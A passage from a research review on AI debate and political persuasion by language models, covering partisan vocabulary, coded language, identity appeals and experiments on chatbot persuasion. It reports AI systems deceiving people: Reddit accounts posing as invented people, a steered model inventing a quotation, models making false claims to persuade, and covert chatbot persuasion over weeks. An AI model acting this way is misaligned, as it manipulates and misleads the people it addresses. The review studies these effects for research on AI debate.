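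Quoting a real unlikely messenger is different because the risk falls on the person quoted. A developer who publicly supports permits may face higher costs or angry partners no matter who repeats his words. The debater can still search selectively for such a developer, as with the legislators in the earlier calculation, but one is harder to find when the bill is bad. With the invented rates above, a developer's support should raise the judge's probability that the bill is good to 0.71 if she came across him by chance. That probability should be 0.48 if the debater searched ten developers to find one supporter, and 0.21 if it searched a hundred.

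In the experiments on welfare, death panels and climate change, Republicans who took a position unusual for their party seemed to gain some credibility with both parties. A debater could therefore quote the Republican commissioner to any judge without knowing the judge's party.

The opponent's best reply may be to ask what the messenger stands to gain. A developer who has already built his data centres might welcome permits because they would keep competitors out. If the opponent can show this, the judge should treat the developer's support as what anyone in that position would offer.

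## Studies of partisan vocabulary and coded language

A debater can signal a side through word choice without quoting anyone or naming a party, as the Republican version of the permit argument did with "hard-working ratepayers". For such wording to distort verdicts, a language model must be able to write in a party's vocabulary, and a judge must vote differently because of it. Researchers have good evidence that models can write this way and that software can detect it. Those findings don't establish that the wording changes a judge's vote, which has to be tested in experiments on listeners.

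### Guessing a party from one phrase

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how much a speaker's wording reveals about their party, using speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. They split the speeches into two-word phrases, dropped very common words and procedural language, and estimated how often each party used each of about 508,000 phrases.

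Now imagine an observer who knows all these rates, starts at even odds on a speaker's party and hears a single phrase, j. If Republicans use it at rate qⱼᴿ and Democrats at rate qⱼᴰ, the observer's probability that the speaker is a Republican should become

ρⱼ = qⱼᴿ / (qⱼᴿ + qⱼᴰ).

In 2007–08, Republicans said "tax increase" about 87 times in every 100,000 phrases and Democrats said it 20 times. If an observer initially thinks a speaker is equally likely to belong to either party, hearing the phrase raises the probability that the speaker is Republican from 0.5 to 87/107, or 0.81. Republicans said "oil company" 20 times in every 100,000 phrases and Democrats said it 65 times, so hearing that phrase instead lowers the probability to 0.24.

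Gentzkow and colleagues define partisanship as the probability that the observer can expect to put on the speaker's true party, averaged over everything the speaker might say:

π = ½ Σⱼ qⱼᴿ ρⱼ + ½ Σⱼ qⱼᴰ (1 − ρⱼ).

The first sum covers Republican speakers and the second covers Democrats. π would be 0.5 if both parties used every phrase equally often and 1 if they had no phrases in common.

One phrase usually reveals very little about a speaker's party. Even "tax increase" would turn up in only about 3% of one-minute Republican speeches. The researchers therefore also calculated the average probability an observer would assign to the speaker's true party after hearing a full minute of speech, or about 33 phrases. That probability was 0.54 in the 1870s and only 0.57 in 1990, but it had reached 0.73 by 2008.

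The rise in partisan language in congressional speech began with the 1994 election, when Republicans led by Newt Gingrich won control of Congress. By then, consultants such as Frank Luntz were identifying effective wording and passing it on to candidates. Gentzkow and colleagues think this kind of innovation is the most likely cause, though they can't prove it. Most of the rise came from the parties using different words for the same topic, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", rather than discussing different topics. Debaters can also choose their words in this way, even when the question sets their topic.

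### How weak signals add up

Suppose that 55% of the phrases a Republican uses are ones Republicans slightly favour, and 45% are ones Democrats slightly favour, with the shares reversed for a Democrat (the numbers are invented). Each Republican-leaning phrase multiplies the odds that the speaker is a Republican by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each Democratic-leaning phrase divides them by the same amount. Most of the phrases cancel out, but the surplus grows with the length of the speech:

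| Phrases heard | Republican-leaning | Democratic-leaning | Probability that the speaker is a Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 33 | 27 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 0.98 |

*Each row after the first shows a Republican whose speech has exactly the average mix.*

A debater in Carro and colleagues' format can write up to 300 words, which would take about two minutes to say aloud and might contain 60 or 70 such phrases. The debater could therefore reveal a side fairly clearly without using any phrase an opponent could object to.

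The calculation treats every phrase as independent evidence, a simplification that Gentzkow and colleagues also make. Someone who has said "death tax" once will probably say it again, so the repetition adds little evidence. A human judge also doesn't know the rates for half a million phrases, so she will notice less than the ideal observer.

Measures of partisan wording in debate transcripts can also overstate partisanship when phrases are rare. If two randomly chosen speakers each use a neutral phrase once, there is an even chance that both belong to the same party, and if they do, the phrase looks perfectly partisan. Rare phrases produce so many of these coincidences that a standard estimate showed high partisanship even after Gentzkow and colleagues assigned the speakers' parties at random. By that estimate, language was as partisan in the nineteenth century as it is now. The bias would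 be worse in a few hundred debates, which contain far less text than the Congressional Record, but it is easy to check for by shuffling the party labels and measuring again.

### A partisan direction inside a language model

Language models pick up these patterns too. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for them inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and recorded the numbers it computed at each of its 32 layers. For each layer, she trained a probe, a simple classifier that scores how Republican each tweet looks.

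The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945. To see what that means, take one Republican tweet and one Democratic tweet at random. The AUC is the chance that the Republican tweet gets the higher score, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three Republican tweets score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three Democratic tweets score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. They form nine pairs, and the Republican tweet scores higher in eight of them, which gives an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89. (The name stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of Republican tweets that a cutoff correctly catches against the share of Democratic tweets it wrongly catches, as the cutoff moves.)

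The share of tweets the probe labels correctly depends partly on the cutoff, so an AUC of 0.945 does not mean that it labels 94.5% of them correctly. On tweets not used to train the probe, the AUC was slightly lower, at 0.935. If the same politicians wrote tweets in both sets, the probe could have succeeded partly by recognising their individual habits, which would not help with an unfamiliar writer.

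When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Many tweets carry no political signal, which lowers this figure, but she also concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than its answers show. Asking a debater whether its own argument sounds Republican may therefore be a poor way to detect party cues.

Tam next took 150 prompts and changed the model's internal numbers while it was writing, pushing them along the probe's direction towards one party or the other. When the model completed a sentence about a $15 minimum wage, it cited an Economic Policy Institute study on gains for low-paid workers after a leftward push, and a study from the libertarian Cato Institute on costs to families after a rightward one. On Medicare for All, a rightward push produced a quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman,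 that Tam could not trace to anything he had said.

An opponent could expose the invented quotation as false, but other differences were only in tone. The model called Senator Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" when pushed leftward and "the radical left" when pushed rightward.

The steering was less consistent than these examples suggest. Both versions opposed repealing Obamacare. The leftward version quoted Barack Obama against adding seats to the Supreme Court, while the rightward one said that a law adding seats would be constitutional. Removing the partisan direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either, since the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, of which her probe found only one.

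Tam also argues that the model reflects a user's inferred politics back at them. The steering experiments can't show that by themselves, because Tam, not a user, moved the model along the direction. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports related evidence that language models could reliably identify people's politics even from discussions that were not explicitly political. The models were more confident when people used politicised words, including "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". If the judge in a debate can ask questions, a debater might guess the judge's party from the wording of those questions, even if the organisers have hidden it.

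### Recognising coded terms

Unlike party vocabulary, which is often open, coded language depends on some listeners missing the signal. Much of its history in the United States concerns race. *Trumping the Equality Norm* (Anspach, 2021) describes how politicians stopped defending segregation openly after the civil rights movement and spoke of states' rights instead, which let them deny any racist motive.

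Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, made the first large computational study of coded terms, which they call dogwhistles. They compiled a glossary of more than 300 and tested whether GPT-3, then a leading model, could identify them and explain their meanings. Its success varied widely with the type of term and the group it targeted. Software for detecting toxic language also missed hateful messages that used coded terms.

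GPT-3 is several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. Later researchers have worked on problems that a glossary can't solve, such as words that are coded only in some contexts. "Soy" is usually a food, but in some circles it implies that a man is liberal and therefore weak. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) presents a large dataset for training models to distinguish these uses. Coded terms also change, and *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) studies how to find new ones. *IYKYK* (2025) tests whether models can identify and decode the private language of extremist groups.

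These tests measure whether a signal is recognised, which is different from whether it persuades anyone. In 2007–08, Democrats in Congress used the phrase "dog coalition" about 90 times in every 100,000 phrases, and Republicans never used it. The phrase comes from the name of the Blue Dog Coalition, a group of moderate House Democrats. It identifies a speaker's party almost perfectly, but there is no reason to think it would persuade anyone.

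### A hymn that only some listeners recognised

A phrase can also appeal to the few people who recognise it while most others don't notice it. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people. The words come from "There Is Power in the Blood", a hymn familiar in Pentecostal churches.

An experiment built on that line used a video of a fictional candidate, Mike Reynolds, giving a short speech about compassion. Only the last sentence varied. It contained the hymn's phrase, an openly religious statement or nothing religious. One group of viewers consisted of Pentecostals who knew the phrase, and the other came from a general national sample and did not know it. They gave their first impression of Reynolds on a scale from 1 to 5:

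| Last sentence | Pentecostals who knew the phrase | General sample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing religious | 3.47 | 3.66 |
| Phrase from the hymn | 3.94 | 3.61 |
| Openly religious | 3.73 | 3.44 |

The open statement won over Pentecostals but put off other people, especially those who disliked religious language in politics. The hymn's phrase pleased Pentecostals at least as much and barely reduced Reynolds's support among everyone else.

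This difference could matter to a debater that doesn't know who is judging. With an audience split equally between the two groups, the coded phrase would improve the average impression by 0.21 points and the open statement by only 0.02. A debater may need to know which group each judge belongs to before citing a party endorsement, but not before using coded language, because judges outside the intended group tend not to recognize it.

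The coded phrase had a smaller advantage when viewers said how likely they were to vote for Reynolds. The same calculation gives a gain of only 0.05 points, because the general sample's average also fell, from 3.35 to 3.21. Choosing a candidate also differs from judging a policy argument. A voter may reasonably want a representative who shares her faith, but she learns nothing about data-centre permits from a debater's familiarity with hymns.

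Listeners can infer specific loyalties from such signals. *White by Another Name?* reports four experiments with a total of 4,307 American Christians. In one, White Christians who read about a politician concerned about anti-Christian bias thought he would also be more willing to fight for White people, though he had not said so. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the signal makes the listener think the speaker is more likely to share her interests.

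### "Inner-city families" and "poor families"

Mendelberg (2001) developed the best-known theory of how coded racial appeals work. She argued that many White Americans resent Black Americans but also believe in racial equality. An openly racist message makes them aware of this conflict, so they reject the message. A message about "welfare" or "crime" can activate the resentment without their noticing, but it loses its appeal once someone points out the racial content. If she is right, a debater can easily and effectively counter an opponent's coded appeal by pointing it out.

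White (2007), in *When Race Matters and When It Doesn't*, tested the effect of changing a few words. In 2006, his participants read a news story about two congressmen debating cuts to food stamps and other welfare programmes. The Democrat warned that the cuts would hurt Black, "inner-city", "poor" or "working American" families, depending on the version. A control group read about a broken vase. White then looked at which people supported more spending on food stamps:

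| Families named in the story | White participants: most minus least prejudiced | Black participants: strongest minus weakest group identity |
|---|---|---|
| No story about welfare | +28 | −30 |
| Black or African-American | +34 | +40 |
| Inner-city | −54 | −27 |
| Poor | −13 | +15 |
| Working American | +8 | −1 |

*Differences in support for spending, as percentages of the scale, after accounting for other attitudes. Neither difference in the control group is statistically significant.*

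Among White participants, prejudice was linked to opposition to food stamps only when the story used the term "inner-city." Black participants who felt closely tied to other Black Americans became more supportive of food stamps when the story named Black families, but not when it used "inner-city." The term did make Black participants more likely to list crime among the country's main problems (37%, against 19% in the control group), which may have led some to distance themselves from the families in the story.

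These results concern priming, a change in how strongly an attitude shapes an opinion. If priming makes prejudiced readers more opposed and unprejudiced readers more supportive, average support can stay the same, and so can a debater's win rate. The estimates are rough because only 34 White participants read the "inner-city" version. The wording also changed more than tone, since inner-city families and working families are different groups, and a reader may reasonably care which would lose benefits.

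In White's other experiment, a coded cue worked against the speaker. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, white participants read a Democrat's argument that the country should wage war on poverty instead. Those who felt coldest towards Black people became much more supportive of invading. A debater could likewise hurt its own case by using a phrase without knowing what it signals to the judge.

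### When exposing the code stops working

Gregory Huber and John Lapinski soon challenged Mendelberg's theory with a much larger experiment, which found that neither open nor coded racial messages had much effect. In *Racial Priming Revived* (2008), Mendelberg countered with 17 studies in which racial cues had changed opinion. She argued that Huber and Lapinski's participants had barely noticed the differences between the messages, and that many had probably never seen the advertisement assigned to them. Huber and Lapinski had also asked about racial attitudes just before showing the advertisement, which could have primed all the participants. These are serious objections to the null result, but most of the studies supporting her were small, and small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

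Later experiments challenged a different part of the theory. *The changing norms of racial political rhetoric* (Valentino, Neuner and Vandenbroek, 2018) reports four nationally representative survey experiments. Racial attitudes strongly predicted opinions whether the message was coded or openly hostile. Many people recognised the hostility but were no longer angered by it. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) reports two more experiments, one before Donald Trump's rise and one after his election. In both, the distinction between coded and open messages did not hold for appeals against Black people.

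Valentino and colleagues attribute the change to shifting norms about how politicians may talk about race. *The "Racist Card"*, presented at a conference in August 2026, disputes that explanation but agrees that recent tests of the theory have failed.

The newer results weaken the case for relying on opponents to expose coded language in AI debate, because a judge may recognise the signal and not mind. They also give debaters less reason to hide such signals. The results don't show that adding a coded phrase to an argument wins votes, because racial attitudes might shape people's opinions just as strongly without any message.

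In *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang report experiments in which talk against elites activated hostility towards minorities without mentioning them. They attribute this to how often politicians combine the two themes. The line "Big Tech wants hard-working ratepayers to foot the bill" in the permit example is also talk against an elite, and in some judges it might stir up attitudes unrelated to power lines.

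To find out whether wording affects verdicts, researchers would need to run the same debate with two names for the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax". They could use a classifier to choose pairs of terms with clearly different party associations, then compare how judges from each party vote. Including judges who don't recognise the associations would help to distinguish the effect of a partisan signal from the effect of more vivid wording.

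## Whether identity appeals add to information when a language model persuades

When a language model writes the case for permits as a Republican, it may change its evidence as well as its vocabulary, replacing an argument about the water table with one about property rights. If Republican judges then find the case more convincing, the cause could be the voice or the new argument. Researchers have tested persuasive language models on more than 100,000 people, and the results mostly point to information as the cause of persuasion. They are much less clear about whether a speaker from the listener's own side would add to that effect.

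### Varying the facts and the speaker separately

A researcher could write four versions of the argument for permits. Two contain only two checkable facts, and the other two contain ten. Within each pair, one version opens with "As a fellow Republican" and the other with a neutral phrase of the same length, so that the identity doesn't take space from the facts. Each Republican judge reads one version at random and rates the bill. If F is 1 for the versions with ten facts and G is 1 for those with a Republican speaker, average support is

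a + bF + cG + dFG.

The extra facts add b when the speaker has no stated party. The Republican identity adds c to the short argument and c + d to the long one, so the interaction d measures how much the extra facts change the effect of the identity. AI debaters will usually have plenty of facts, so c + d is the most useful number for AI debate.

Research on human audiences supports more than one guess about d. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that arguments were no less persuasive when people also saw a party leader's position, which suggests that d is near zero. But d would be negative if judges use the speaker's party to fill gaps in what they know, and positive if they more readily believe facts from their own side.

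The experiment also needs a version with a Democratic speaker, because any personal voice might persuade better than none. Afterwards, the researcher should ask judges which party they thought the speaker belonged to. If they didn't notice the speaker's identity or didn't believe it, a null result is weak evidence that identity has no effect.

Estimating an interaction takes many judges. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and n judges read each version, the standard error of d is 50/√n. Having an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction would require about 4,900 judges per version, or nearly 20,000 in total. Asking judges for their opinion beforehand would reduce the number needed. No published trial appears to have all these features, but several have some of them.

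### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, varied the information side of this design. Their three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, the researchers measured people's opinions on a 100-point scale and compared them with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

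The models received one of eight sets of instructions at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. The next-best strategy gained 1.37 points over the basic instruction. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction.

One of the eight strategies, called "norms", resembles an identity appeal because the model had to show that other people agreed with the position, especially people similar or important to the listener. An example would be telling a rural Republican that most rural Republicans support permits. Only the information strategy gained more than 1.37 points, so the norms strategy gained at most that much. But a model that describes who agrees has less room for facts, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing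 information with a norms appeal, not of adding a norms appeal to information.

The information strategy worked largely by increasing the number of claims. The newest version of GPT-4o in the study made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given this instruction and fewer than 10 when given the others. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so something else about the information strategy may explain part of its effect.

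When that GPT-4o version had to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many, because another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information. There was no opponent to challenge these claims. In a debate, an opponent could expose many errors if a debater made 25 claims and nine or ten were false, so using information might add less to persuasion there than it did here.

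Voters also respond to chatbots that argue for the other side's candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to chatbots favouring Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This result doesn't show how much a fellow Trump supporter would have moved them. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, notes that both this study and the UK one attribute the persuasion to information rather than tailoring.

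Instructing a model to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such instructions made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

### Messages written for a particular listener

Tailoring a message is different from claiming an identity, since an argument can suit a rural Republican without claiming to come from one. Tailoring is still relevant because a debater that knows its judge could use that knowledge to choose which identity to claim. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, most scholars agree that targeted messages persuade, while sceptics doubt that different groups respond differently to the same message.

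Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalisation produced a small gain of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Some versions used the listener's party, ideology and demographic details, and none gained more than a point. In an evenly balanced permit debate with the spread of opinion assumed earlier, a gain of 0.43% of the scale would raise a debater's share of verdicts from 50% to 50.7%. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 80,000 verdicts with tailoring and as many without, so the difference might barely affect training on verdicts.

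The same experiments included a procedure that resembles training a debater. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore favoured replies with more information. It might also favour identity appeals if the candidate replies contained convincing ones.

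Tailoring can also fail when the guess about the reader is wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages on four issues for 8,587 people. Some messages drew on the reader's real characteristics, some on false ones, and some on none.

| Message | Average effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Not tailored | 6.20 |
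| Tailored to the reader's real characteristics | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false characteristics | 3.12 |

*Percentage points. Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant.*

On these estimates, a debater that has to guess its judge's background would do better not to tailor its message, since even a correctly tailored message is no more persuasive than a generic one. But the result varied by issue. On NATO, accurately tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 points and falsely tailored ones by only 0.96.

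Readers barely noticed the tailoring. Those who received an accurately tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say their message would appeal most to someone somewhat like themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4's messages may have relied on wrong assumptions about what these groups believe or on stereotypes of them. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they agree with their critics that the experiment doesn't show that AI tailoring can't work.

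Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, controlled content more tightly. They ran two studies with a total of 3,681 people, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 either sent each person a generic or tailored message or held one of two kinds of six-turn conversation with them. The researchers reduced each text to a one-sentence summary and found that the core arguments were much the same across conditions. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The studies could detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could easily have missed a gain as small as 0.43.

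Argyle and colleagues deliberately left out explicit group cues because earlier research suggested that information persuades only when strong cues about the sender's group are absent. Their design holds the facts roughly constant but omits the identity cue that the permit experiment would add.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) studied small social networks in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. They asked 1,265 people to rate political statements as true or false. A chatbot then sent some of them accurate information in a style, and from news outlets, that it predicted they would like. These people moved further towards the truth than a control group that heard only from other participants. The study had no untailored chatbot, so the accurate information alone could explain the whole difference. But shifts were larger when the chatbot's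 messages mixed sources of different political leanings, which fits Kahan and colleagues' advice to put speakers with varied values on each side of a debate.

### A chatbot that speaks as a partisan

A closer test of identity has the model adopt the voice of the listener's party. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, told GPT-4 to write with the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican without naming a party. The "hard-working ratepayers" version of the permit argument works the same way. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged.

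Messages in the voice of the reader's own party scored 1.23 points higher than ordinary GPT-4 messages when arguing for these positions and 1.28 points lower when arguing against them, but neither difference was significant. On some topics they did better than messages in the other party's voice, by 4.26 points when arguing that elections were rigged and by 3.69 points when opposing vaccine mandates.

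This is weak evidence against identity appeals, because readers correctly identified the voice's party only 46% of the time. If the voice works only on people who recognise it, the average effect would be less than half the effect on those people. The model could also use different arguments for each party, so the gains on elections and vaccines may have come from the arguments rather than the voice. The researchers expect that open party cues could have larger effects.

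Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, gave a chatbot an explicit party identity. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it with the chatbot. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot claimed to belong to the participant's party or the other one, and whether it agreed with the participant. They varied stance rather than information alongside identity, but their trial comes closer than the others to testing a chatbot that claims to be a fellow partisan.

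People's feelings about the parties changed, but their own positions on the issue did not. Participants who heard a chatbot from their own party disagree with them placed their party about 5 points further from themselves on a 100-point scale than those whose chatbot agreed with them. Most of that difference remained at least a month later. They apparently learned something about their party but didn't treat it as a reason to change their minds. A Republican judge who dislikes permits might likewise conclude from a supposed fellow Republican's argument that her party is divided, and still vote no.

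Chatbots also lost trust when they claimed a party and then departed from its usual position. A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them lowered trust in AI about twice as much as a disagreeing chatbot from the other party, both measured against an own-party chatbot that agreed. Even a chatbot from the other party that took the participant's side lost more trust than one that disagreed as expected. Human politicians seemed to gain credibility by breaking with their party in the experiments on death panels and climate change, but an AI that breaks with the party it claims may just look fake.

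People discussed issues they had chosen themselves, in at most four exchanges, so their positions may have been unusually hard to change. They would be easier to persuade about something like an obscure permit bill.

Claiming to be human seems to add nothing either. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college tuition that state residents pay. Claude told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human. Overall, the chatbots raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. The effects of the two claims differed by 0.00 points immediately and 0.018 points after five weeks.

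The standard error on the first comparison was 0.033, so the data are hard to reconcile with a benefit of more than about 0.065 points, or 18% of the chatbot's total effect. That is good evidence about the effect of being human, but being human doesn't put a speaker on anyone's side in a political dispute. Party might matter more, at least when it works against the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that messages portraying ChatGPT as biased towards the other party made it less persuasive.

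### Redrawing the in-group

A chatbot can try to change whom listeners see as part of their group, instead of joining the group itself. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tested this with 658 White Americans who discussed immigrants from Latin America with GPT-4o. The chatbot stressed a common American identity in one condition, said that immigrants could be both Latin American and American in another, and stressed the differences between the groups in a third. A control group talked about technology.

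The common and dual framings made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The separate framing had no detectable effect. People in the common-identity condition were also more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by signing a petition (3.85 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale). But the overall test across the four conditions was not significant, and the framings did not detectably change how many people signed up for emails from organisations that help immigrants.

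In the common-identity condition, 65% of participants failed a question about the chatbot's main message, often because they thought it had argued for dual identity. The researchers relaxed the exclusion rule for that condition but still excluded 35% of its participants, compared with 2% of the control group. Excluding people after the conversation at such different rates can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

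The chatbot also gave different arguments for each framing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the identity appeal from the effect of the arguments. A debater could similarly describe farmers and townspeople as one community of ratepayers. The opponent could reply that the permit affects the two groups differently, a kind of challenge that none of these chatbots had to face.

### Invented people on Reddit

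In the best-known trial of AI speakers with personal identities, researchers at the University of Zurich posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The trial ran from November 2024 to March 2025 without its participants' knowledge. The accounts posed as people, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

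Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft, the researchers claimed the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The forum's moderators revealed the trial in April 2025 and complained to the university. Their rules banned undisclosed AI comments, nobody had consented to take part, and the accounts had lied about race and trauma to people discussing sensitive subjects. Reddit's chief legal officer also condemned the trial, and the researchers decided not to publish it.

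The claimed success rate can't show how much the invented identities contributed, because the researchers didn't randomise them or post the same comment with and without one. The model chose when to invent a person, so comments with an invented identity may have differed from the others in topic, evidence and tone. The human commenters weren't a matched comparison group either, and some may have put little effort into their replies.

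Many of the identities also claimed experience rather than membership of the reader's group. Someone who says he is a trauma counsellor is claiming to know things that the reader doesn't. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, this claim raises k, the probability that the speaker knows the answer, whereas "as a fellow Republican" raises c, the probability that he shares the listener's interests. Even a clear result from Reddit might therefore be better evidence about the effect of false expertise than about the effect of party.

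### Eight weeks of hints against one conversation

A field experiment indicates how large any of these effects could be outside a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

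The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. The effects on support for a payment of $1,500 a month were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on that 60% was about 0.034/0.60, or 0.057, still less than a sixth of the overt effect.

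Users had come to trust the platform slightly more over the first four weeks, but the familiar assistant seldom argued and still had little influence. A debate judge is more like the people in the overt conversation. She has agreed to read arguments about one question, so she isn't protected by the difficulty of raising the subject, which limited the covert chatbot.

The gain from tailoring looks very small next to an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. In the UK experiments, the gain was about 5% of the average persuasive effect. The same share of 0.36 would be 0.016 standard deviations, less than the effect of the eight weeks of hints. This comparison is not direct evidence about identity, because the field experiment did not vary identity in either kind of persuasion.

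### Two readings of the small effects

The trials fall short of the permit design in different ways:

| Trial | Facts and arguments | Speaker's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Varied through instructions | No assigned party |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Free to change with tailoring | No assigned party |
| Argyle and colleagues | Core arguments similar | Group cues left out |
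| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | Free to change with the voice | Party implied by wording |
| Kim and colleagues | Changed with the chatbot's stance | Party stated |
| Chen and colleagues | Same position, text free to vary | Human or AI, no party |
| Jeboda and colleagues | Changed with the framing | Varied the immigrants' group, not the speaker's |

Identity appeals may add little once a model supplies good information. Tailoring added less than a point, a partisan voice added nothing overall, and a stated party identity changed how people saw the parties without changing people's own positions. The trials cover different models, countries and issues, so a large effect would probably have appeared in at least one of them.

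The other reading is that hardly any of these studies tested a convincing in-group speaker. Most readers couldn't tell which party GPT-4's partisan voice was meant to represent, and people trusted chatbots with a stated party less when they departed from that party's usual views. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) warns that a model speaking for the other party may produce a caricature, and a model speaking for the listener's own party could do the same. Real parties and leaders have much larger effects than these imitations. Tappin and Hewitt's party cues moved opinion by 8% of the scale, almost 20 times the gain from personalisation, although they chose issues on which cues were likely to work.

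The first reading seems more likely when the debater says "as a fellow Republican". The judge knows that she is reading an AI, so better writing can't make the claim true, and the closest experiment found no effect on people's positions. The second reading is harder to dismiss when the debater quotes a real Republican commissioner, because the judge can believe that he belongs to her party whatever she thinks of the AI quoting him. Researchers could test this in a debate by keeping the commissioner's words and the ten facts the same and changing only whether the transcript calls him a Republican, a Democrat or neither.

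## Experiments on the perceived political slant of the model

A debater can give a party cue without using partisan language, because many judges already believe that language models lean one way politically. A Republican who thinks of the model as liberal may read its case for data-centre permits as a Democrat's case, even if it discusses only tariffs and water tables. She then has less reason to think that the debater shares her interests. Because the cue comes from her own belief about the model, the debate contains no sentence that the opponent could refute or the organiser could delete to remove it.

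### What readers see in unlabelled answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived slant by asking readers about it. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Americans then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

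On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. The differences between models were large. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for two of them, on a scale where zero means no slant and negative numbers mean a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17 and seemed to favour Democrats on 27 topics and neither party on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02 and seemed to favour Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither party on 21.

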